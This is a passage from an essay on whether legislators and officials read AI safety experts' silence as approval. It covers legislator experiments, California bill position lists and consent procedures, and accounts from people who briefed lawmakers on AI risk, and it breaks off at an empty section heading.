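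None of these surveys reports how many officials could name an independent AI safety expert. That number would be useful because officials wouldn't be surprised by silence from experts they had never heard of. A survey could ask officials to name up to three people outside AI companies whose judgment of a safety framework they would trust, and whether they know what each person thinks of a recent framework. If most officials named no one, few could be relying on a particular expert to warn them of problems, though some might still expect objections from experts in general.

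### An experiment with 7,300 legislators

In *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe a test of what legislators do when they receive expert information. In late 2021, they worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. The emails included an invitation to a December webinar on AI for state legislators.

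Schiff and Schiff wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random. Some legislators received a narrative, such as the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received neutral, factual information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type came in two versions, one emphasising technological competition, such as that between the US and China, and the other emphasising ethics.

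The researchers then counted how many legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email and narratives raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 legislators in the control group had engaged, about 128 would have done so after receiving expert information and 134 after a narrative.

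Legislators were therefore more interested in expert information than in a description of the organisation offering it. But a story interested them at least as much as expert information did. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes similar research at Penn State on substance use. A lab with a good story about a patient its model helped could compete for legislators' attention with a researcher who has better evidence.

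Legislators responded equally well to emails about ethics and emails about competition. Engagement was higher in states with less experience of AI policy, so an expert may find a receptive audience in a state that has never passed an AI law. Engagement was lower in legislatures with fewer staff and resources, which probably need outside help most.

Legislators in the control group also received an email from the think tank, with a link to its website, so they did not meet with silence. No legislator was told in any version of the email that experts had declined to judge a bill. Schiff and Schiff measured interest in learning more, which doesn't show whether legislators who clicked came away more worried about AI, less worried or simply better informed.

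Adding a group that received no email wouldn't solve the problem either. Legislators in that group wouldn't know that the think tank had considered writing to them, so they would have no silence to interpret. The comparison would instead show how much an email increases engagement. An increase would be a reason for experts to speak up even if nobody mistakes their silence for approval.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports that four field experiments in two state legislatures found no effect from lobbying. If legislators often ignore lobbyists who come to see them, the silence of people who stay away is unlikely to have a large effect on their votes.

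Other evidence is more encouraging for experts. In another podcast episode, the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes giving legislators in a Southern state information about randomly chosen bills to see whether it changed their positions. The episode also covers research on legislators who moved to a new committee mid-term. Their usual cosponsors began voting with them more often on the new committee's subjects.

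Legislators evidently take cues from better-informed colleagues. One committee member who wrongly believes that experts approve of a bill could therefore mislead several others who have not considered the experts' views. A phone call correcting that member could also correct the others.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies told officials that a relevant group had taken no position and then measured what they concluded. A researcher could do this by adapting the memo experiment suggested earlier to an AI bill. Officials would all read the same one-page summary of the bill, with one of four endings assigned at random. The ending would state that three independent AI safety experts support the bill, oppose it, or declined to comment, or it would not mention experts. Officials would then rate the bill and say how likely they were to vote for it or recommend it.

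The supporting and opposing versions show how much these officials care about what experts think. If both versions produced the same ratings, the officials would be ignoring experts, and their interpretation of a refusal to comment would hardly matter. The table gives invented results for officials who do care, as the percentage willing to back the bill.

| How officials interpret "declined to comment" | Experts support | Experts declined | Experts not mentioned | Experts oppose |
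|---|---|---|---|---|
| As approval | 65% | 62% | 52% | 40% |
| As uninformative | 65% | 52% | 52% | 40% |
| As a hidden objection | 65% | 44% | 52% | 40% |

Silver and Shaw's experiments give some reason to expect the last pattern, since their participants distrusted people who wouldn't take a side. But an official who never hears from experts is like someone whose summary doesn't mention them. If that summary did nearly as well as the one with expert support, officials might be assuming that silent experts approve. Or officials might be unimpressed by support and worried only by opposition.

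To separate those explanations, the researcher could ask officials what percentage of AI safety experts they think support the bill. Officials who assume approval by default would give a high number even when the summary did not mention experts. The question might make them think about experts for the first time, so the researcher should ask it after they have rated the bill.

The researcher could also test whether officials notice that experts are missing. Before any question mentioned experts, officials would write down what else they wanted to know about the bill. If 5% of those whose summary left experts out asked what experts thought, most officials in that position probably don't notice the silence, which they would have to do before it could affect their decision.

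Recruiting enough officials would be the main difficulty. A study would need about 390 people per version, or nearly 1,600 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of ten percentage points between two versions. Jacobson and colleagues' 129 legislators would give only about 32 per version, with a margin of error of about 25 points on each comparison. Penta Group's 2,060 policymakers and staff would be enough. A researcher with a smaller sample could show each official four different bills, each with a different ending.

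The bills and the experts' positions should be real if possible, because officials who discovered that a researcher had invented an expert's opinion might refuse to take part in later studies. With a large enough panel, the researcher could find some experts who support a bill, some who oppose it and some who decline to comment on it, and randomise whose response each official sees.

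## How legislatures and regulators record the absence of objection

Some official procedures let a measure go ahead unless somebody objects. The result is the same whether the people who kept quiet liked the measure, disliked it or had never heard of it. A legislature or agency can therefore act on silence without mistaking it for agreement. In some of these procedures, only other officials can object, so an AI safety expert's silence has no effect.

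### Positions on file in California

Before a California committee hears a bill, its staff write an analysis for the members. The analysis normally ends with a list of the organisations that have registered support or opposition by writing to the committee before its deadline. In August 2025, for example, Encode (2025) and its allies wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee to support the 17 July version of SB 53. An organisation can also support a bill if the author amends it, or oppose it unless the author does.

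People can register positions at the hearing too, but they get little chance to explain them. When the Assembly's privacy committee heard SB 1047, a 2024 bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, the chair allowed each side two witnesses, who had two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Everyone else could give only their name, affiliation and position.

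Staff also record when nobody writes in. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 1104, a data broker bill, states that "no timely support or opposition" had reached the committee. A late letter would not have counted. The lack of opposition is no more evidence that everyone liked the bill than the lack of support is evidence that everyone disliked it.

A bill can have an empty list of opposing arguments after people have already opposed it. In its analysis of a budget bill, the Assembly Budget Committee (2023) recorded the arguments in support and opposition as "None on file", although eight state senators had voted against the bill.

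### Consent calendars

California legislators pass many uncontested bills in batches, without debate. Under the Legislature's joint rules, a committee can recommend a bill for the consent calendar if its author asks, every member present votes for it, and nobody at the hearing speaks against the version the committee approves. Any member can later have the bill taken off the calendar and returned to ordinary debate and a vote.

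One set of roll calls from June 2026, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2026), covers four bills. The committee recommended two for consent and advanced the other two, which had drawn votes against, without that recommendation. Committees also use consent calendars to get through their own agendas. At a March 2026 hearing transcribed by CalMatters (2026), the same committee planned to take two of its eight bills on a single motion.

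An AI safety researcher could keep a bill off the consent calendar by attending the hearing and opposing it. If no researcher attends, the record shows a unanimous vote and a recommendation for consent, but not whether any researcher knew about the hearing.

### Unanimous consent in the US Senate

A bill can pass the US Senate without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Party leaders usually begin by "hotlining" the bill, messaging every senator's office to ask whether the senator objects. Senators who object tell their party's leader, sometimes within hours. If nobody objects, a senator asks on the floor for unanimous consent, and the presiding officer asks whether there is any objection. A single senator can block the request. Otherwise the Congressional Record shows that the bill passed without objection, with no count of supporters.

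In March 2022, the Senate used unanimous consent to pass a bill that would make daylight saving time permanent. Several senators said afterwards that they hadn't known the request for consent was coming.

The Senate also used unanimous consent in February 2025 to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had publicly warned that the bill would lead to censorship. But only senators can object on the floor, so the bill still passed "without objection". An expert who opposes a bill has to persuade a senator to object.

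### Silence procedures between governments

International bodies often adopt texts by a silence procedure. The chair sends member governments a final draft, and it passes unless one of them objects in writing by a deadline. Diplomats call objecting "breaking silence". NATO works this way. The UN General Assembly also used the procedure in 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting, and gave governments at least 72 hours to object. In 2024, negotiators used it on drafts of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement that covers AI governance, and governments broke silence on at least one draft.

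A government that dislikes a text can let it pass and circulate a statement of its reservations. It might do this because it thinks the text is better than nothing, or because it doesn't want to be the only country to block it. The record then contains both the adopted text and the reservations of a government that did not object to its adoption.

### Points nobody raised in a rulemaking

US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite written comments, often for 30 to 60 days. Anybody can comment, and the agency must answer the significant points when it issues the final rule. If someone later challenges the rule in court, judges will often refuse to consider an objection that nobody raised in the comments, which lawyers call forfeiture. The Clean Air Act explicitly limits challenges to objections that were raised with reasonable specificity during the comment period,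 and courts have done much the same under other laws. In *Koretoff v. Vilsack* (2013), a federal appeals court refused to consider some California almond growers' arguments against a rule on treating almonds for salmonella, because the growers had not raised them with the Agriculture Department.

Suppose an agency proposes that labs report any model that is good enough at hacking, but sets the threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it. An evaluator notices, but neither the evaluator nor anyone else comments. If an advocacy group sues a year later, the court may refuse to consider its best argument, that the threshold is too high, because nobody raised it with the agency. Judges can refuse whether or not they think the evaluator approved of the threshold, because they want agencies to have a chance to fix mistakes before anyone sues. A single comment raising the problem would normally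 have preserved the argument for everybody.

Experts' silence matters most in notice-and-comment rulemaking, because anyone can object and a missing objection can have legal consequences. The docket shows who commented and on what, so an official can at least distinguish a topic that drew no comments from one that drew only favourable ones.

### Passing without approval

Consent calendars, unanimous consent and silence procedures give the same result whether everyone entitled to object strongly supports a measure or none of them cares about it. They record only that none of these people objected. A senator who opposes a bill but expects to lose the vote 99 to 1 may let it through to save time.

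Silence can also count against a proposal. A California bill needs yes votes from more than half of all the members of each house, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Three state senators didn't vote when SB 53 first passed the Senate 37–0. Under a silence procedure, they would have helped the bill pass. Their opinion of it could have been the same in both cases, so the effect of silence under a given rule doesn't show what the silent person thinks.

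### Who was on the lists for SB 1047 and SB 53

The official analyses of California's two main frontier AI bills show how incomplete a list of positions can be. The first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 was its narrower successor.

The table shows how some well-known organisations appeared on five of the lists. In order, the lists come from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the California Assembly's privacy committee, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) and the Assembly's privacy committee. A dash means the organisation was not listed.

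| Organisation | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, April 2025 | SB 53, 9 September 2025 | SB 53, 11 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Support | Support | Support | Support | Support |
| Future of Life Institute | Support | – | – | Support | Support |
| FAR AI | Support | Support | – | – | – |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor | Sponsor | – | – | – |
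| Center for Human-Compatible AI | – | – | Support | Support | Support |
| METR | – | – | – | – | – |
| University of California | – | – | – | Support | Support |
| Anthropic | – | – | – | – | Support |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta | – | – | – | – | – |
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Oppose | – | – | Oppose |

Redwood Research and FAR AI are nonprofits that do technical safety research, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI is a research centre at Berkeley. The Chamber of Progress is a technology trade group.

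Many AI safety groups did register. The June 2024 list for SB 1047 has 39 supporters, including student groups at Harvard and MIT, and 19 outright opponents, nearly all of them business groups. One was the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents traffic-control companies. No frontier labs or individual scientists appear on the list.

The final committee list for SB 53 has 56 entries in support. Three of them refer to the same organisation, Encode, so the count overstates how many organisations backed the bill.

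### What an aide would conclude from one page

An aide who read only the June 2024 list would learn that several AI safety groups supported SB 1047 and that business opposed it. They might also conclude that the big labs were neutral and that academics had no objections.

The labs were not obviously neutral, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade group on the list of opponents (The Nation, 2024). By August, Google and Meta had written to lawmakers to criticise the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had registered lobbyists working on it. Anthropic, though, grew more supportive after the bill's author accepted some of its amendments. TechNet's position did not show these differences between its members.

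Academics disagreed about the bill. In August, AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California wrote against it, according to CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton publicly supported it at around the same time. An aide who had taken the scientists' absence in June as approval of the bill would have been wrong about the first group and right about Bengio and Hinton, and would have had no way to tell them apart.

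Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, opposed SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter. She explained that she had not written earlier because she rarely wrote to the California Legislature about state bills and had not expected this one to move quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Experts who follow dozens of bills may also wait until a bill advances before commenting, which would make silence early in a bill's life especially weak evidence of approval.

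The April 2025 analysis of SB 53 lists 16 supporters and, under opposition, "None received". At that point the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Its author later expanded it to require transparency from the largest AI companies, according to a press release from Encode. A July committee analysis from the California Assembly lists two business groups as opposed and a coalition led by the state chamber of commerce as opposed unless the bill was amended. An aide who cited the April list in support of the later bill would have been relying on a lack of opposition recorded before the transparency requirements were added.

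Lists can also be out of date on the day staff compile them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, becoming the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The Senate's floor staff verified their list the next day and did not include Anthropic. The Assembly committee's analysis two days later included it, but the analysis's author cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions because the latest amendments had come out only the previous week.

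Even a correct entry reveals little about a group's opinion of the labs. AI Lab Watch, one of the websites where Zach Stein-Perlman assessed labs' conduct, is listed alongside Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53. The lists also don't record reservations. In April 2024, the Future of Life Institute was listed simply as a supporter of SB 1047, although it had warned that relying on private donations for the bill's computing cluster could let industry influence regulation. The institute is missing from the June list, and readers can't tell from the list whether it had changed its mind or hadn't written to the new committee.

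METR is missing from all five lists, but its views reached legislators. In the April 2024 analysis, the Center for AI Safety quotes METR's warning that developers needed to check carefully whether new models could cause catastrophic harm. An aide would have missed the quotation by reading only the list, and might have counted METR as a supporter of the bill after skimming the letter.

### Whether officials rely on the lists

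Officials pay attention to registered opposition. The September analysis of SB 53 summarises the main groups' positions on its second page and describes amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The amendments removed a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee's staff noted that this last change left outside testers and auditors unprotected. By accommodating registered opponents, legislators thus made some of the people best placed to find problems less likely to object in future.

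There is much less evidence that legislators draw conclusions from who is missing. The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 13–0 for SB 53 in April, after its staff reported no timely opposition. The Assembly's privacy committee voted 10–0 for the expanded bill in the summer, even though several business groups opposed it by then. The votes therefore don't show that the absence of recorded opposition in April reassured anyone.

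The phrase "no timely opposition" shows that staff sometimes notice silence, because their standard format requires them to check for it. But they notice that nobody at all has objected, not that AI safety experts in particular haven't. On a contested bill, industry opponents fill the opposition section, and nothing prompts staff to record which experts are missing.

### Organisations that stay off the lists

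Some organisations are missing from the record for reasons unrelated to their views, though legal restrictions explain fewer of these absences than one might expect. US charities can lobby as long as it isn't a substantial part of what they do. Under a formula that many of them can choose, a charity that spends $2 million a year on its mission could spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying, far more than a letter costs. Redwood Research and FAR AI, both charities, registered positions.

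Private foundations are more constrained, because a federal tax on their lobbying is almost a ban. Other charities may avoid taking positions on bills because their funders dislike it, they want to look neutral, or nobody on staff knows the rules. Some set up a separate organisation to lobby, as the Center for AI Safety did with its Action Fund. The Action Fund's absence from the SB 53 lists could mean that it disliked the narrower bill or was busy with something else. Government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute would rarely take a public position on a state bill.

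Universities can take positions, but they seldom do so to represent their researchers' opinions. The University of California supported SB 53, a bill that made the university the preferred home for a new computing cluster and allowed it to receive private donations for that purpose. Its support may have had more to do with the cluster than with safety frameworks. The university's absence from the SB 1047 lists did not reflect the views of its academics, since researchers on seven of its campuses later opposed that bill.

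A committee can avoid some of this by asking for advice. Federal tax rules don't count a charity's technical advice as lobbying if a committee requested it in writing, so METR could tell a committee what it thinks of a bill without using any of its lobbying allowance. A request from a single legislator or their aide doesn't qualify.

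## What officials have told and asked those who brief them

People who brief officials on AI hear what those officials believe, so their accounts are the closest thing to direct evidence of how officials interpret silence. Most of the officials they describe knew very little about AI, and many had missed even the experts' loudest warning, so they probably hadn't noticed what the experts left unsaid. A few did notice that lab researchers weren't asking anyone to stop them. Those officials seem to have doubted the researchers' warnings, which is different from thinking the researchers approved of the labs.

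### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024. Its staff explain the danger and then ask them to support a short statement. The statement cites the 2023 warning about extinction, describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

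The first account of these meetings is García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). García Martínez's follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, continues the account to February 2026. lgonza, a member of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, co-wrote an analysis that includes later figures and declared the conflict of interest.

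| Up to | Meetings | Support for the statement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians, plus eight meetings with staff only | About one in three of those briefed |
| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians | Over 100 parliamentarians |
| May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 parliamentarians |

About 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians in the first series were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had done little more than use a chatbot occasionally, for example to help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, though one staffer said ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. Staff also had little time to learn. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none.

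In his briefings, García Martínez showed parliamentarians the list of people who had signed the 2023 extinction statement. Some were surprised, or even uncomfortable, to find the heads of the leading AI companies on it. The statement was about 18 months old when the briefings began, and it was probably the best-known warning AI experts had ever issued. Parliamentarians who had missed it are very unlikely to have tracked which experts had stayed quiet about a particular lab, or to have been reassured by their silence.

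The surprise suggests that these parliamentarians had expected something else, perhaps that people who build a product think it is safe, though García Martínez doesn't report what they had assumed or why. They might have got that impression from never hearing a complaint, or from technology firms, which several MPs and their staff said often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

One parliamentarian, after hearing about the risks, said that if a company were developing a system with unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it". This belief could affect policy much as reading silence as approval could, since either lets an official assume that somebody competent is handling the problem. But the parliamentarian was relying on company directors rather than outside experts, and could have agreed with a safety researcher's public criticism of the company while still expecting the board to act.

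Other parliamentarians had heard experts' warnings and didn't believe them, so they weren't misreading silence. They argued that technology executives exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investment. García Martínez usually replies that the scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some lab employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak out.

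Most of the questions García Martínez describes officials asking are basic. Parliamentarians liked having somewhere to ask "silly questions" about how AI works. One interrupted an explanation to ask what a single legislator could do about the problem. Nobody in either account asks why experts haven't objected to a company's safety framework. We would expect this if most parliamentarians didn't know the frameworks existed.

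### What parliamentarians assumed about each other

Before the campaign had many supporters, several staffers and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians later did. The staffers and MPs had apparently misjudged their colleagues. They took many colleagues' silence to mean unwillingness, when most of them had probably not considered the question.

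The first ten supporters were the hardest for ControlAI to recruit. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing ControlAI to their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to get involved once they saw people they trusted doing so. This fits the earlier evidence that legislators take cues from better-informed colleagues. An MP deciding whether to sign may therefore care more about the silence of other MPs than that of AI researchers.

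Ministers hear about AI much more often than these backbenchers, and mostly from companies. lgonza and a co-author counted 314 AI-related ministerial meetings at the UK's technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Industry outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone outside industry had 28 between them.

Participants in Weaver and Hamby's experiments expected absent people to share the opinions that the participants had heard most often. If ministers reason the same way, these meetings could lead them to think that experts in general are comfortable with the labs. That would be the clearest case in the British evidence of officials taking silence as approval. But the records list only who met whom, not what the companies said or whether any minister wondered about the absent researchers.

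### Officials who noticed something missing

The best evidence that officials notice experts' silence is a comment by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He was responding to a 2025 essay by Ishual and Mateusz Bagiński that urged lab employees to speak out. Soares saw a huge difference between people at labs saying that AI is risky and the same people asking governments to shut everyone down, including themselves. He called the absence of the second message "conspicuous", linked to one example of somebody noticing it, and said he had heard similar responses from multiple elected officials.

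Soares didn't name or quote these officials. If his account is right, they had taken the first two of the four steps from silence to a decision. They noticed that lab staff weren't asking anyone to stop them, and they expected people who believed in the danger to do so.

It's less clear what the officials concluded. Another comment in the discussion said that people in policy organisations could already dismiss the warnings by saying that lab staff "clearly don't actually believe that" and would act differently if they did. An official who thinks this way has inferred that the warnings are insincere or exaggerated, which is different from inferring that a safety researcher has looked at OpenAI's framework and found it adequate.

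Both inferences could lead a legislator to vote against a bill, but different evidence would correct them. One detailed criticism from a respected researcher might change the mind of a legislator who believes experts approve of a lab's framework. If the legislator instead believes lab researchers don't mean what they say, another warning in the same terms won't help much. The researcher would have to ask for something that someone merely promoting the technology wouldn't want, such as a halt to their own company's work.

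Soares thinks modest requests from advocates cause the same trouble. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he asks why people who really believed AI might kill everyone would propose a bill calling for annual safety reports. He thinks this mismatch makes the proposal look "fishy" and leads politicians to suspect an attempt to protect established companies from competition. A friend of his who helped draft California's SB 1047 drew nearly the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares concedes that the bill's history fits both views.

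### "Do the experts support stopping?"

In the same discussion, Ishual, the pen name of Samuel Buteau, said he had it on very good authority that some politicians, after hearing that many experts fear extinction and hearing the case for stopping the race, ask whether the experts support stopping. They may also wonder whether the experts just want more money for their own projects.

This is second-hand, and Buteau doesn't say how many politicians asked or in which country. He also has a professional interest in the answer, since he leads ControlAI's work in Canada, where it has briefed more than 120 MPs and senators. But the question is believable, and a politician who asks it has not taken silence for approval. They have noticed that people can worry about something without wanting to stop it, and they want to know whether that is true of the experts.

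If the briefer answers that many lab researchers haven't taken a public position on stopping, the politician, who had never thought about those researchers before, learns of their silence from the briefing itself. The politician might then reasonably conclude that most of them don't want to stop.

Ishual also imagined a politician who is considering proposing a pause and wonders whether experts would publicly oppose it. Silence is a risk to this politician, because an official who wants to restrict a lab needs some confidence that researchers won't tell reporters the idea is foolish. Officials can safely leave a lab alone without knowing what researchers think, so silence may favour inaction even when nobody interprets it as approval.

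Briefers can now answer the politician's question by showing the list of people who signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. In Canada, they can also point to parliamentary testimony. Connor Leahy, who had complained years earlier about the "loudest silence", told a House of Commons committee that the country should prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil. Gabriel Alfour, who runs the technical side of an AI safety company and helped found ControlAI, testified beside him.

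Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute also testified at the Canadian hearings, according to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). An MP who heard them would know that some experts support stopping. But these witnesses came from organisations that campaign on the issue, so the MP would still have to guess what researchers at Google DeepMind or OpenAI think.

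### Whether a few more voices would matter

Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind safety researcher, doubted that officials would respond to a handful of lab employees when Hinton had already given the warning and the heads of the labs were not asking for the labs to be shut down. Officials already hear some people call the race madness and others deny it. Nanda expected a public campaign by lab staff to only add a few names to the first group.

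Nanda thought this would be true even if half of all lab safety staff spoke out, because many of the others sincerely disagree and would say so. An official who asked what lab safety researchers wanted would find "a mess of disagreement". That impression would be more accurate than assuming they all approve of the labs, but it wouldn't give the official much reason to act.

Soares replied that policymakers are confused about whether the danger is real, partly because lab staff never say that the world would be better off without the race. He also argued that researchers give the labs their "implicit approval" just by working there. He thought policymakers would be much more likely to be alarmed if every alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems do what people intend) resigned in protest.

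Nanda answered that policymakers can't easily tell who counts as an alignment researcher. Much of the ordinary work of making a model follow instructions could pass for alignment, and most of the people doing it aren't especially worried about catastrophe and wouldn't quit. A lab could point to them and say its safety work was continuing. If Nanda is right, officials may misread even a mass departure unless the people leaving explain why.

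The disagreement depends on whether officials care more about how many experts object or about who those experts are. If the number matters more, a dozen more names will make little difference, because hundreds of researchers have already signed warnings. But a lab employee who asks for a halt is a new kind of source for officials who discount executives as salesmen and campaigners as alarmists. The earlier arithmetic supports Soares, since an objection from someone who almost never objects is strong evidence. It also supports Nanda, because several colleagues could cancel much of that effect by publicly saying the opposite.

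García Martínez's choice of examples gives Soares some practical support. When a parliamentarian dismisses the warnings as hype, García Martínez mentions employees who gave up money to speak. Someone who has made this argument in dozens of meetings presumably finds it useful, but García Martínez doesn't report how often it changed anyone's mind.

Nanda asked Soares to say more about his conversations with elected officials, but the discussion turned to how to change the culture inside labs. As a result, the most relevant evidence in the exchange is only one sentence long.

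Another participant suggested a simpler explanation of how the 2023 extinction statement might have influenced policymakers, which was that they learned from it that many experts were worried. The participant wasn't sure how much difference the statement had made. If this explanation is right, experts should speak up because officials haven't heard from them, whether or not anyone has mistaken their silence for approval.

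### Accounts from Congress

In May and June 2023, the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil had 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff. ChatGPT had been out for six months, and Wasil found that Congress had no settled views on AI policy. Many staffers seemed eager to learn, and many asked whether Wasil had draft legislation. Wasil thought the meetings had mostly made AI risk a higher priority for the offices.

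Wasil also asked other people who worked on AI governance about their contacts with Congress, and the vast majority had never talked to congressional staff. These offices had therefore heard almost nothing from the experts. Wasil describes the people there as curious and lacking opinions. If they had read the experts' silence as a sign that all was well, Wasil should have met many who thought the labs had the problem under control.

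A commenter who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018 was less impressed and thought that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. Wasil's meetings were also an imperfect test of how staff react to experts' deepest worries, because Wasil usually listed loss of control over AI among other dangers without emphasising it. A staffer could have left thinking it was a minor concern.

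When the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research with congressional staff, it got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". The staff seem to have thought a ban too far from anything Congress might do, and nothing in the group's description suggests that they rejected it because lab researchers hadn't asked for one. The group also met a fair amount of scepticism about big technology companies that came to Washington to talk about the need for regulation. It thought this scepticism was probably justified, because most of those companies later reversed their positions.

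García Martínez quotes a writer from the same group on how little some offices knew. In February 2025 the group met a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't simply read a large language model's reasoning from its internal workings. Two months later, the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is.

The writer also reports that in December 2024, at least five offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Staff who believed the law protected lab employees would have overestimated how likely those employees were to object, and could have read too much into their silence. The writer doesn't say whether any did.

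Soares describes a dinner in late 2024 at which he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what really worried them. The boldest raised concerns such as future AI helping Iran work out how to produce nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried about AI improving itself and wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests' caution had evidently not persuaded the official that the danger was small.

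MIRI also reports that some members of Congress privately praised a forthcoming book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger, but that none would endorse it publicly. Because these members know from their own behaviour that people can agree with a warning without saying so publicly, they may be less likely than most people to assume that researchers who stay quiet are content.

When members of Congress mention AI insiders in public, they tend to cite something the insiders said. In May 2023, after OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to the Senate, one lawmaker told Fox News that warnings from people like Altman and Elon Musk were a reason to step back and think. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi displayed a reported remark by OpenAI's chief scientist about building a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence (U.S. Congress, 2025).

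### Eli Crane's question

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held in April 2026. The guests included AI executives, academics and people who use AI at large companies. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction".

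Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI was going to kill us, but that the federal government should seriously fund safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress didn't act on national security concerns. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told lawmakers that constituents expected them, not companies, to provide protection. Of the three, only Atkinson clearly answered Crane.

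That Crane asked at all suggests he had not assumed the experts were content. His question also made silence more meaningful than usual. If a panellist who feared extinction had kept quiet after being asked so directly, Crane could fairly have concluded, under Goldberg's presumption, that the panellist was unworried.

Crane could not have learned nearly as much about the wider field. The article names no safety researcher from a frontier lab among the guests, and he couldn't learn from the panel's answers what such researchers believed. A legislator who wants to know could ask the same question of a panel that includes them.

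Several members came to the roundtable already worried. Many mentioned Anthropic's announcement that it was limiting access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place. A member who thinks this way may do nothing about a lab's framework for reasons that have little to do with experts.

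### Who agrees to a meeting, and what they say in it

All these accounts come from people who want to influence officials, and most of them want more experts to speak out. García Martínez's second article argues for more advocacy, and Soares was promoting a book. Soares says he can't share all the details of his dinners with officials, and that people sometimes tell him the officials were probably just saying what they thought their supporters wanted to hear.

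The officials were not a random sample either. A parliamentarian who accepts a 45-minute briefing on AI risk is probably more curious about it than one who ignores the invitation. Someone who already believed that experts were happy with the labs might see no reason to attend. The briefings could therefore miss many officials who read silence as approval, along with many who have never thought about AI.

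Parliamentarians who do attend may not say what they think. García Martínez found them polite and unlikely to call a meeting a waste of time, and so gave more weight to actions such as signing the statement or introducing a colleague. An MP who thought most researchers were comfortable with the labs might not say so to a campaigner who had just explained why they shouldn't be.

García Martínez wrote two long articles about what parliamentarians believe and misunderstand, and neither includes a remark like "I assumed the experts were fine with this, because none of them complained." Such a remark would strongly support the case for speaking out, so García Martínez had a motive to include it. Its absence is modest evidence that officials rarely say this, though they may believe it without volunteering it, and nothing in the articles suggests that anyone asked them.

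Briefers could easily find out whether officials read researchers' silence as approval. Before showing an official any list of signatories, they could ask what most AI safety researchers think of the way companies are handling the danger, making clear that "I don't know" is a good answer, and then ask how the official formed that impression. ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, according to Andrea. If its staff had asked each of them, they could estimate, to within about six percentage points, the share of lawmakers willing to take the meeting who assumed that researchers approved.

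## What officials cited when they acted on frameworks, releases and bills

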